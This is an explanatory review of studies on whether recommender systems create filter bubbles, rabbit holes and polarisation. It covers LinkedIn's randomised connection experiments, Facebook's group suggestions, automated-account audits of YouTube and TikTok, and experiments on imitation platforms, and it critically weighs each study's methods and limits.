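LinkedIn removed this kind of doubt by varying its suggestions at random. In experiments between 2015 and 2019, it gave more than 20 million members different versions of "People You May Know", its tool for suggesting connections. The versions gave different weights to the chance that a member would send an invitation, the chance that the other person would accept, and how much the two would interact afterwards. Some versions produced more weak ties, meaning ties between people with few contacts in common for the size of their networks, and others fewer. At least one reduced weak ties while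 leaving the total number of new ties about the same. Suggestion rules can therefore change whom people connect with without changing how many connections they make.

Researchers analysed the experiments to find out which ties lead to jobs. They counted a job move when a member joined a company at least a year after one of their contacts had, provided the two had already been connected for a year. In the ordinary records, ties with many mutual contacts were the most likely to precede such a move. When the researchers used the random variation instead, they found that each additional mutual contact raised the chance of a job move up to about ten mutual contacts, and lowered it beyond that.

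The ordinary records were misleading because careers and networks shape each other. People in the same line of work share many contacts and move between the same firms, whether or not any one tie helps them. Interests and networks may shape each other too. LinkedIn's experiments could have separated cause from effect, but the researchers measured job applications and job moves and did not ask members what they had become interested in. The experiments did not noticeably change how often members posted, commented or sent messages, which is the result most relevant to the engagement side of the feedback loop.

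### Extremist groups on Facebook

Joining a group can change a feed more abruptly than adding a friend, because the posts of all its members become available at once. The best-known figure on group suggestions comes from a leaked internal Facebook presentation from 2016, credited to Facebook sociologist Monica Lee. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported on it in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret, where a small set of hyperactive users had outsized influence. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", chiefly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

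By the company's own count, its tools were suggesting extremist groups to users, and most of the people who joined such groups did so through those suggestions. It is much harder to tell from this figure how much the tools increased joining, because some of these people might have joined anyway. Suppose that 100 people join extremist groups, 64 of them through suggestions. If none of the 64 would have joined otherwise, the tools raised the total from 36 to 100, nearly tripling it. If three-quarters of them would have found the group by another route, the tools raised the total from 84 to 100, an increase of 19%. Aiello and Barbieri note that research on Amazon estimated this share at three-quarters for clicks on recommended products. The share for extremist groups could be far higher or lower.

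The figure also lacks a comparison with other kinds of groups. If suggestions also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, the tools weren't favouring extremism in particular, though they were still helping it spread. The article doesn't give the number of joins behind the percentage or define "extremist". Data on joins doesn't show what people believed beforehand or whether the groups changed their views.

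According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, data scientists on Facebook's Common Ground team found that some interest groups, often built around hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. Other groups seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonise outsiders. A tool that suggests groups could therefore widen or narrow a user's contacts, depending on which ones it suggests.

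Facebook declined to tell the Journal how it had dealt with the problem described in the presentation. A spokeswoman said the company had "learned a lot since 2016" and had strengthened its policies. The day after the article appeared, Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, accused the Journal of ignoring critical facts. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020) wrote that Facebook no longer recommended groups and Pages that repeatedly broke its rules or shared material that fact-checkers had rated false. He neither disputed the 64% nor offered a newer figure, so readers cannot judge from his reply how well the restrictions worked.

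### Four suggestion rules on one network

Companies rarely publish comparisons of suggestion rules, but outsiders can test several rules on a copy of a real network. Iwanaga and Tajima (2025) did this in *Analysis of Echo Chamber Formation by Friend Recommendation*, using 48,000 public X accounts, the 709,000 follows between them and 1.6 million of their posts. For each rule, they repeatedly added the follows it suggested and measured the network again. Their main measure was modularity, which is high when far more ties fall within groups than would in a random network.

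| Rule | Whom it suggests | Effect on modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Content similarity | The user with the most similar content | Steady rise |
| Most common neighbours | The user with the most mutual contacts | Accelerating rise |
| Adamic-Adar | The same, with less weight on mutual contacts who know everybody | Accelerating rise |
| pSALSA | Users reached by a random walk that goes alternately forwards and backwards along follows | Steady rise |

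All four rules made the network more grouped. Under the two mutual-contact rules, the grouping accelerated through the same loop as in the simulated networks, in which each tie within a group makes the next one more likely. The random walk also uses only follows but avoided this acceleration, so suggestions based on the network need not speed up the grouping. It also drew each user's suggestions from more communities than any other rule, including the one based on content.

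This study starts with real users but simulates what they do next. Iwanaga and Tajima assume that everyone accepts every suggestion and that nobody's opinions change, so the results show the pressure each rule exerts, not what X's users would do under it. A denser network can also be more politically mixed. For *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues had automated accounts follow Twitter's real suggestions in 2022. These accounts ended up in denser but less politically uniform networks than other automated accounts that followed people their contacts had retweeted.

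### When friends do the recommending

Friends can also act as recommenders. On Beidian, a Chinese shopping platform, users earn a fee when a friend buys something they recommended over the messaging app WeChat. The platform's software also makes recommendations. In *Bringing Friends into the Loop of Recommender Systems*, Piao, Zhang and colleagues examined three months of records from 2020, covering 2.5 million users.

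Among users who received only the software's recommendations, the range of product categories shrank over the three months, even though the software typically had to include at least three categories in every ten items. When Piao and colleagues shuffled the order of each user's recommendations, the rapid decline disappeared. They take this as evidence that repeated interaction with the software caused the narrowing. But the shuffle shows only that the recommendations narrowed over time, which a change of season or stock could also have caused.

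The software's recommendations narrowed more slowly for users who also heard from friends, and these users clicked on 7.8% of what they saw, against 7.4% in the other group. Friends may have helped by bringing in information from outside the loop. One interviewee recommended moisturiser after noticing a friend's dry skin, and another remembered that a colleague missed food from home. When users respond to such recommendations, their responses give the software information about needs that their earlier clicks had not revealed.

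The two groups were similar in age, sex and length of membership, but users were not assigned to them at random, so their tastes may have differed from the start. Friends supplied only 1.6% of all recommendations on Beidian, but users bought what friends recommended at a much higher rate, which may help explain how so small a share could have such an effect. Friends widened the range of categories each user saw, but they also tended to recommend best-sellers, which steered users towards items that were already popular.

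All of this evidence concerns what Beidian showed its users, and one interview shows why it is risky to infer their interests from it. A woman in her twenties liked looking at a fashionable style of clothing that didn't fit her. She kept clicking on it, and it gradually crowded the clothes that did fit out of her recommendations.

### From a new tie to a new interest

Few studies track whether a suggested tie later changes what the user likes. To do so, researchers would need to vary suggestions at random, record which ties formed and which of the new contacts' posts the user saw, and measure the user's interests before and after without relying on clicks. LinkedIn's experiments randomly varied suggestions on a very large scale, and adding surveys to a similar experiment would largely meet the need for a measure of interests other than clicks.

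Such a study would still have to be large and long. If Ruth has 200 contacts and a new suggestion rule replaces four of them, only about 2% of the posts from her contacts will differ, assuming everyone posts equally often. Any effect on her interests in the first few months would probably be too small to detect without surveying many people. The effect could also grow as the new contacts led to others, and a short study would then miss most of it.

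## Audits with automated accounts

Records of real users reflect both what a platform offers and what people want. An automated-account audit separates the two by replacing the person with a script. Researchers create accounts, set what each one watches and for how long, record what the platform recommends, and compare accounts that differ in one respect. For example, to measure how Ruth's three running videos changed her feed, they could give two accounts her viewing history, have only one watch the running videos to the end, and count the running videos in both feeds the next day.

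Audits with scripted accounts test only the first part of the feedback loop, which is how a user's engagement affects what the feed shows. The accounts have no interests to change, so these audits can't measure whether a feed would shift anyone's tastes or opinions. Because the script stays the same throughout, they can still show a feed narrowing when nothing about the user has changed.

### Separating an effect from noise

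Two accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two new accounts with the same location and script. Hashtags on videos from different accounts overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with about 20% for videos within a single account's feed. An audit three years earlier had found 35% similarity between accounts. Researchers therefore need identical control accounts to measure how much feeds differ by chance alone.

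Control accounts can also show that a measure is misleading. Auditors often treat a fall in the popularity of recommended videos as a sign of personalisation, since a feed tailored to one person should contain more niche material. In one comparison by Mosnar and colleagues, the average play count fell by 64% for accounts that liked videos matching set interests or from set creators, and by 66% for control accounts, which liked nothing.

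Earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most, but in a 2025 audit, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed, but part of the difference could be that the recommender never received likes and follows made through the website. The data TikTok provided at the researchers' request listed the videos their accounts had watched almost exactly but, for most accounts, left out those likes and follows.

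Many early audits of YouTube had the more basic problem of not accounting for personalisation. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covers 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommender leads to extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic videos. Fourteen found that it does, seven had mixed results and two found that it does not. Only four of the 23 built up viewing histories so that recommendations could be personalised.

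### Two audits of political videos on YouTube

The largest audit gave its accounts such histories. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 accounts in five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its group for 30 seconds apiece. To place a video on the political scale, the researchers found Twitter users who had shared it and counted the prominent left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those users followed:

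slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

A video with 30 such figures on the right and 10 on the left scores 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and "very right" starts at 0.6.

Homepage recommendations largely matched the accounts' training. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of very-right accounts. Across the first eight recommendations, these shares fell to 34% and 48%. Even very-left and very-right accounts got some videos from the other side.

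The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. Haroon and colleagues found no meaningful rise in ideological extremity. The average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. This average could change little because it covers only videos already in the account's own group. A drift from right to very-right videos would instead raise the share of very-right videos. For very-right accounts, that share was about 70% higher than at the start after the first video and 37% higher after 20, so it did not climb steadily as the rabbit-hole metaphor implies it would. Very-left accounts saw little change in their share of very-left videos.

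Recommendations from problematic channels became more common, rising from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. They then declined, perhaps because the researchers' list of such channels didn't cover the obscure ones recommended at later steps. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one problematic channel. Even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would be enough for a third of accounts to encounter one. The list is broad, with categories ranging from "QAnon" and "WhiteIdentitarian" to "Socialist".

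Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reached a different conclusion about YouTube's political lean. When their accounts had no history, only 3% of recommendations were for news and politics, and of those 51% were Center, 42% Left and 6% Right. Each account then watched 30 videos from one political class and 30 from another, while the researchers counted how many it took for the new class to overtake the old one on the homepage for good. Switching from Far Left to Far Right took 29 videos on average, while switching from Far Right to Far Left took two. Finally, the accounts watched whichever video came first on the homepage, 30 times in a row. Recommendations tended to return to the centre, and the two extremes had the weakest pull.

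| | Haroon and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 in five groups | 360 in six groups |
| Training | 100 videos, 30 seconds each | 30 videos, favouring widely viewed ones |
| How videos get a label | One by one, from the Twitter users who shared them | By channel, from earlier researchers' lists |
| Recommendations recorded | First 8 on the homepage, then 20 "up next" steps | First 20 on the homepage |
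| Apparent lean | Right | Left |

Differences between the two audits' labels could explain much of their disagreement. In the smaller audit, late-night talk shows count as Left, so a popular comedy clip can count as left-wing politics. Joe Rogan's podcast belongs to a separate class, Anti-Woke, so it isn't included in the Right total. In the larger audit, a clip counts as right-wing if the people who share it mostly follow conservatives, regardless of who made it. Accounts trained on centrist videos in that audit got 44% right or very-right recommendations and 30% centrist ones, but some of those "right" videos might have had a different label in the smaller audit.

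The two methods also leave out different videos, since one can't score a video that too few politically engaged Twitter users have shared and the other can't score a channel that isn't on the lists. The audits also trained their accounts differently, and one measured how well recommendations matched an account's history while the other measured the speed of switching. With so many differences, the audits don't establish which way YouTube leans. In both, recommendations followed a user's history, and following them didn't lead rapidly towards the extremes.

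### Copying a real user's history

Neither audit compares the recommendations with what a person with the same history would have watched anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using viewing histories from a large panel of US desktop users. Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos as a real person. One then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations: one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

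YouTube had the same information about all four accounts until their viewing histories diverged. The differences in what the accounts played next therefore show how the person's real choices compared with what the recommender alone would have supplied.

The researchers repeated this for 125 histories, 93 of them from the small minority of viewers whose news diet was mostly far-right. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrists and widened with the amount of far-right video in the history. An extra 20 far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by roughly 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than sidebar recommendations, and recommendations did not become more partisan as the accounts watched more videos.

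Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession. After bursts of three or four videos, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did. Earlier research had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing later. This seems to be because what the person wants has changed, not because YouTube overreacts to the bursts.

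These findings are evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes partisan viewers further than they would go themselves, at least in early 2023. But the viewers' real choices included videos that YouTube had recommended, and earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes, as with the browser records. The findings also apply only to the recommender as it has worked since the 2019 change.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

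A recommender that keeps basing its suggestions on old interests could hold a user in a narrow feed after those interests have faded. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had accounts watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist's. The average slant of the homepage also became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90.

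Some accounts copied the far-right viewer for 120 videos before switching. Their sidebars adjusted just as fast, but their homepages took longer. The homepage seems to draw on a longer viewing history, while the sidebar responds mainly to recent viewing.

Ruth could therefore clear running videos from a sidebar like this one in a few evenings by watching something else. The accounts fit several months of viewing into two or three days, so the experiment shows how many videos it takes for an old interest to fade from the recommendations, but not how much time. If YouTube also gives views less weight as they age, a month's break might make old interests fade more.

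### Partisan videos on TikTok in the 2024 election

On TikTok, the For You page selects nearly all the videos, so users have less control over what they see. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 runs with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia over 27 weeks. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, which the researchers had matched for popularity. The accounts then spent six days on the For You page, watching each video for up to ten seconds. They collected about 284,000 recommendations. About a quarter of these had English transcripts, and the researchers used language models to classify their political stance.

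On TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material favouring the other side. Videos attacking the account's own party explain nearly all of the second difference. TikTok recommended anti-Democratic videos to Democratic accounts at a rate of 14.2%, and anti-Republican videos to Republican accounts at 5.8%. The rates for videos praising the other side were close, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

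Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether greater popularity could explain the skew toward Republican videos. They simulated recommenders that picked videos in proportion to public engagement figures, such as likes, comments, plays and the creator's followers. (The paper gives the number of simulated recommenders as 48 in one place and 39 in another.) None came close to reproducing the observed skew, and many leaned Democratic. For engagement to explain the skew, the Republican advantage in the combined figures would have had to be 9.4 times as large as it was.

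This rules out a simple popularity effect but not other explanations. The publicly available figures omit watch time, the strongest signal in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues. They also combine everyone's reactions, whereas a recommender predicts how a particular kind of user will react. If people who watch Democratic videos tend to spend longer on attacks against Democrats, perhaps out of annoyance, a system that rewards watch time could produce the skew without favouring either party. A sample of comments did not show Democrats engaging more with the other side, but many people watch without commenting.

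The accounts' training may have contributed too. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators, and TikTok may treat the audiences of politicians and creators differently. Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a lean in the other direction. It ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model decided which videos fitted each account's assigned interest and stance, and the account watched those in full, liked them and bookmarked them. On US politics, the feeds drifted towards videos opposing the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may be responsible. Democrats held the presidency during the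 earlier audit and Republicans during this one, so both results would be consistent with political videos mostly attacking whoever is in power. On vaccines and climate change, the feeds moved towards neutral material.

### Mental-health videos on TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) used automated accounts to study mental-health videos on TikTok, a nonpolitical subject where a narrow feed could do harm. On the first day of a week-long test in January 2026, 30 new accounts searched for these videos. Half used phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half used phrases seeking help, such as "depression help". Each account then watched about 40 recommended videos a day under one of three rules.

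| Rule | Share of videos about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watch mental-health videos 25 seconds longer, skip the rest | About 45% |
| Watch everything for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skip mental-health videos, watch the rest 25 seconds longer | 11–13% |

Under the first rule, the share rose for several days before levelling off. The script had not changed, so the rise came from TikTok's response to it. If a real user's history showed the same pattern, the user would seem to be growing more preoccupied with the subject. The wording of the search hardly affected the amount of mental-health material, but it did affect what kind appeared. Among accounts that lingered, those that had asked for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful ones. Accounts of every kind received potentially harmful videos, including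 some about suicide and self-harm.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, since even accounts that avoided mental-health videos kept receiving some. The evidence for this is weak because every account made a mental-health search, leaving no comparison feed without one, and because the labelling produced many false positives. In a check of 100 videos, the language model flagged every relevant one, but 37% of those it flagged were about something else. If the same error rate held throughout, the model would have flagged about 11% of unrelated videos, and an account that saw nothing about mental health would have scored almost as high as those that avoided the subject. Errors of this size can't explain the 45%, however.

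Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, found no lasting effect of searching on the For You feed. Their accounts posed as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. When the accounts searched for terms linked to harmful content, 35–56% of the results were harmful, based on automated labels that matched native speakers' labels only moderately well. Afterwards, the share of harmful content in the For You feed returned to its earlier level. The accounts scrolled on within a second, which gave TikTok very little watch time to learn from, and lingering on videos seems to affect the feed much more than searching does.

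When an account does linger, its feed can narrow quickly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts with an interest in gaming, food or both that watched about 500 videos a day. Jamie and colleagues cite it for the finding that distinct filter bubbles can form within the first 200 videos.

### Following recommendations and choosing among them

Unlike some automated accounts, real people don't watch every "up next" video or linger on every clip about one subject. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to show how much this difference can matter. Their recommender suggests items from five political categories, based on what similar users have consumed. The two extreme categories appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest.

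Simulated users who picked recommendations at random, as a crude script might, saw increasingly extreme material wherever they had started. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, those who began in the centre rarely received or chose extreme items, and no group chose extreme items more often than it would have from the full catalogue without a recommender.

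An audit with rigid viewing rules can therefore find a path to extreme videos that few people would take. This can happen because the videos are niche, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. They tried only one set of parameters and offer their model as a possible explanation, not as a measurement of YouTube. The model also gives users fixed tastes, so it leaves out the possibility that a few chance encounters make niche material more appealing.

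Automated accounts that follow fixed viewing rules can also understate what some people see. In the experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, the heaviest far-right viewers watched far more partisan material than the accounts that copied their viewing and then followed recommendations. An audit that used only those accounts would have missed the material these viewers sought out.

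## Experiments on imitation platforms

Audits can't test whether recommendations change people's opinions, and records of real users seldom separate the effect of a video from the opinions that led someone to watch it. Traditional persuasion experiments avoid both problems by making one group watch a particular video and another group watch something else. However, they measure the video's effect when nobody can avoid it, and many people would never have opened it on a real platform.

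On a copy of a platform, researchers can assign each participant a recommender at random and still let participants choose from what it recommends. According to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, this separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of users' choices, and it doesn't require access to YouTube's software. Some copies also let researchers control the other users. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), participants spend a session on "Spark Social", a network where a language model runs all the accounts in their feed.

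### One session on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments on a YouTube-like site between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 US participants. The first was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage. For the first three, the researchers collected real videos and YouTube's recommendations for them, then rearranged these into a balanced version and a slanted version. After each video, the balanced version offered two videos from the same side of the issue and two from the opposing side, while the slanted version offered three from the same side and one from the opposing side.

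Suppose Ruth favours a higher minimum wage and takes part in the second study. A week beforehand, she completes a survey that places her in the most liberal third of participants. When she opens the site, it plays a video in favour of raising the minimum wage, and she must watch at least 30 seconds before she can skip to the end. She then sees four thumbnails with channel names and view counts, and picks one. In the slanted version, three of the four agree with the video she just watched. If she picks the one that disagrees, three of the next four will oppose a higher minimum wage.

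Ruth sees up to five videos, none longer than 12 minutes, and can like, dislike or save them. She then answers questions about the minimum wage, her trust in the media and her feelings towards the political parties. Conservatives do the same but start with a conservative video. Moderates start with a liberal or conservative video, chosen at random.

### What people watched and what they thought

The slanted version led people to watch more videos from the side they had started on. On average across the three studies, the liberal share of choices was 6 percentage points higher than with the balanced version for liberals and 12 points lower for conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a gap of about 12 points for both groups. With the slanted version, someone clicking at random has a 75% chance of choosing a video from their starting side at the first choice but only a 53% chance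 at the fourth, because the slant reverses whenever they switch sides. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced version.

Whichever version they had, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had clicked at random. This may understate their preference, because people in a separate test often misjudged a video's slant from its thumbnail.

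The slanted version also changed how long some moderates watched. Those who started with a liberal video in the third study spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site, while those who started with a conservative video in the first study spent 4.9 minutes less. These differences are large compared with the average session of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in a mostly liberal sample were somewhat liberal, and that several conservative videos in the first list of recommendations may have put them off.

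The slanted version hardly changed participants' opinions on the issue, which the researchers scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). It had no detectable effect in most comparisons. The two exceptions were both in the third study, where it moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The second study covered the same issue with participants from a different source and found neither shift. The slanted version also had no detectable effect on trust in the media or on affective polarization, the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other.

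The first video had a clearer effect. Among moderates who used the slanted version, those who started with a conservative video chose far fewer liberal videos afterwards and ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. Neither difference was detectable with the balanced version. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, because the slanted recommender follows the first video with more videos that lean the same way. However, detecting an effect in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the two groups responded differently.

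### Increasingly extreme sequences

The first three studies couldn't test for rabbit holes, because the YouTube recommendations they used did not become more extreme. Liu and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that YouTube recommended slightly more moderate videos after extreme ones. So they built rabbit holes themselves for the fourth study, in which 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences stayed equally extreme throughout, and others grew more extreme. Liberals and conservatives saw videos from their own side, and moderates saw videos from one side or the other.

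Making the videos progressively more extreme had no detectable effect on the opinions of any group. Moderates shifted modestly towards the side they were shown, so the videos' side mattered more than whether they became more extreme. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new. The result applies to short, assigned sequences of videos on one issue. Viewers who seek out increasingly extreme videos themselves might respond differently.

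### The smallest effect the studies could detect

Liu and colleagues calculated that their first three studies each had an 80% chance of detecting a true shift as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on the opinion scale, depending on the study. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of participants moved one step in the same direction on every question, each of which has five possible answers. The studies would probably miss an effect much smaller than 0.02.

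The studies could also miss a large effect on a small minority. If slanted recommendations moved one person in fifty by half the length of the scale and left everyone else unchanged, the average would shift by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a group. They found no differences by age, education, political interest or use of YouTube, but susceptible people might not share any of these characteristics.

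The small difference in viewing also makes the result less surprising. A gap of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to between a quarter and half of one video. Liu and colleagues call the slanted version "dramatically more slanted" than YouTube's own recommendations, but participants watched much the same mix of videos with either version. The studies are good evidence that a change of this size in the recommendations has little immediate effect on opinions, but much weaker evidence about a feed that shows almost only one side.

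Larger studies would be difficult to run. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants, and Liu and colleagues already had trouble recruiting enough people willing to spend this long on a study.

### A ranking that responds to its readers

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a news site where, unlike on the YouTube copy, one participant's choices affected what others saw. The 1,534 participants arrived one after another. For each topic, they saw a ranked list of up to ten articles, clicked on one and could then "highlight" it, much like liking or sharing a post. Each click added points to the article, which changed the ranking for later participants.

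The experiment compared two ways of ranking articles. In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking and each click earned an article one point, whether or not the reader highlighted it. In the other version, readers on the left, in the centre and on the right each had a separate ranking based only on their own group's clicks, and a click followed by a highlight earned 101 points. The topics were immigration, climate change, gender and vaccination. Each version ran three times per topic, for a total of 24 runs of about 250 visits each.

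The table gives the average position of each kind of article, with 1 at the top of the list.

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, shared by everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

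With personalisation and the reward for highlighting, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, although the increase for climate change was not statistically significant. The gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on widened for every topic except gender.

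An earlier experiment with 432 people and fixed rankings helps explain why. People tended to click on articles that matched their views, and each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click. Readers with extreme views highlighted about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for other readers. When highlights earn so many points, the most extreme readers disproportionately influence which articles more moderate readers on their side see near the top. The moderates then click on those articles more, partly because of their position.

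D'Ignazi and colleagues put these measured habits into a model and simulated both versions before testing them on people. The model correctly predicted that clicks would become more extreme and broadly predicted which topics would be most polarised. It also predicted a wider gap between left and right on gender, which the experiment did not find. The simulated readers had fixed views and habits, so a loop between readers and a ranking can make reading more extreme without changing anyone's mind. The experiment did not measure whether participants' opinions changed.

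In the simulations, personalisation separated left from right more than the reward for highlighting did. The experiment can't confirm this because it changed both at once. Its significance tests also treated clicks as independent, although clicks in the same run influence one another through the ranking. With only three runs of each version per topic, the differences between individual topics are less certain than the tests indicate.

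### Arguments and news selected for the reader

*How algorithmically curated online environments influence users' political polarization* (Kelm, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports two German experiments that separated the effect of agreeable content from that of algorithmic selection. In October and December 2020, 843 people used a discussion site. The first session was about banning plastic packaging for fresh food, and the second was about banning genetically modified crops. Each participant saw six arguments, either all for a ban or all against it. For some participants, an algorithm selected the arguments that people with similar opinions had found convincing. The others saw randomly selected arguments. Kelm and colleagues call these quasi-experiments because they could not randomly assign participants' existing opinions.

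| Outcome | Agreeable arguments | Opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of opinion, packaging (−3 to 3) | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| Strength of opinion, modified crops (−3 to 3) | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Affective polarization, packaging (−8 to 8) | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| Affective polarization, modified crops (−8 to 8) | 1.73 | 1.22 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in opinions on modified crops. Because the study had no comparison group that read about something unrelated, the differences may have arisen because opposing arguments softened people's views, not because agreeable arguments polarised them.

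Algorithmic selection had less effect. It made no detectable difference on packaging, where the algorithm had little data and its choices were not significantly more convincing overall than random ones. On modified crops, opinions were slightly stronger after algorithmic selection than after random selection (1.15 compared with 0.90), whether the arguments supported or opposed people's views. This was the algorithm's only significant effect among the four outcomes tested, and it may have occurred because more persuasive arguments strengthen opinions in either case.

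In *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States a series of lists of six news articles about migration. Participants chose one article to read from each list. One group used a like-minded recommender, which favoured articles that people with similar politics had rated highly. A second group used a balanced recommender, which drew half of its suggestions from articles that other political groups had rated highly. Both recommenders also took account of the participant's earlier choices. A third group received random articles.

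Compared with random articles, the like-minded recommender made moderates' opinions on migration slightly more extreme in both countries. For the most moderate participants, the estimates imply that opinion extremity rose by 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the effect is limited to moderates, but the difference between moderates and people with stronger views was not statistically significant in either country. The recommender had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

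The balanced recommender reduced affective polarization among German moderates, by about 5 points out of 100 for the most moderate, but had no detectable effect in the United States. A more balanced selection of news is unlikely to explain the reduction, because people largely undid the balance by choosing articles they agreed with. With the balanced recommender, German centrists read an average of 3.49 articles out of five that their own group had rated highly, almost as many as the 3.68 they read with the like-minded recommender. Only right-wing participants read a clearly more mixed selection.

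These experiments suggest that selecting content by ideology can affect opinions a little, but not consistently across issues or measures. Other short experiments have also had mixed results. According to Kelm and colleagues, Cho and co-authors (2020) found that political videos YouTube had recommended based on participants' own preferences increased attitude and affective polarization. In *Modeling news recommender systems’ conditional effects on selective exposure*, a simulated news site could make people either more or less likely to choose agreeable news, depending on what its recommender was designed to do.

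### Minutes and months

Filter bubbles and rabbit holes supposedly affect people over months or years, but most of these sessions lasted minutes. Liu and colleagues argue that short sessions can still be informative. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments published in *PNAS* and found that participants typically spent only 101 seconds with the persuasive material. Some still changed opinions on contentious issues, so a 23-minute session should have revealed an effect if one-sided recommendations were as powerful as their critics claim.

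That argument counts against claims of rapid mass radicalisation, but it doesn't rule out slow drift. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, five running videos would raise Ruth's interest only from 0.2 to about 0.205, but about 490 would raise it to 2. If a session of slanted recommendations moved opinions by 0.005 on Liu's scale, the change would almost certainly be too small for the experiments to detect, yet forty such sessions would add up to 0.2 if nothing faded in between. People may just as well forget most of what they watched, or hear the other side elsewhere, so that the effects never build up.

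A follow-up survey could show whether effects last. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) surveyed participants in the first two studies again about a week later. They say they did not analyse the answers because they had found no substantial effects on attitudes immediately after the session. That was reasonable for studying whether effects last, but it leaves open whether any emerged later.

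In *Divided by the algorithm*, an experiment with 750 people, participants who spent longer with a recommender that favoured negative news became more affectively polarised. However, participants chose how long to use it, so longer use may not have caused the increase. People who were already angrier may have read more.

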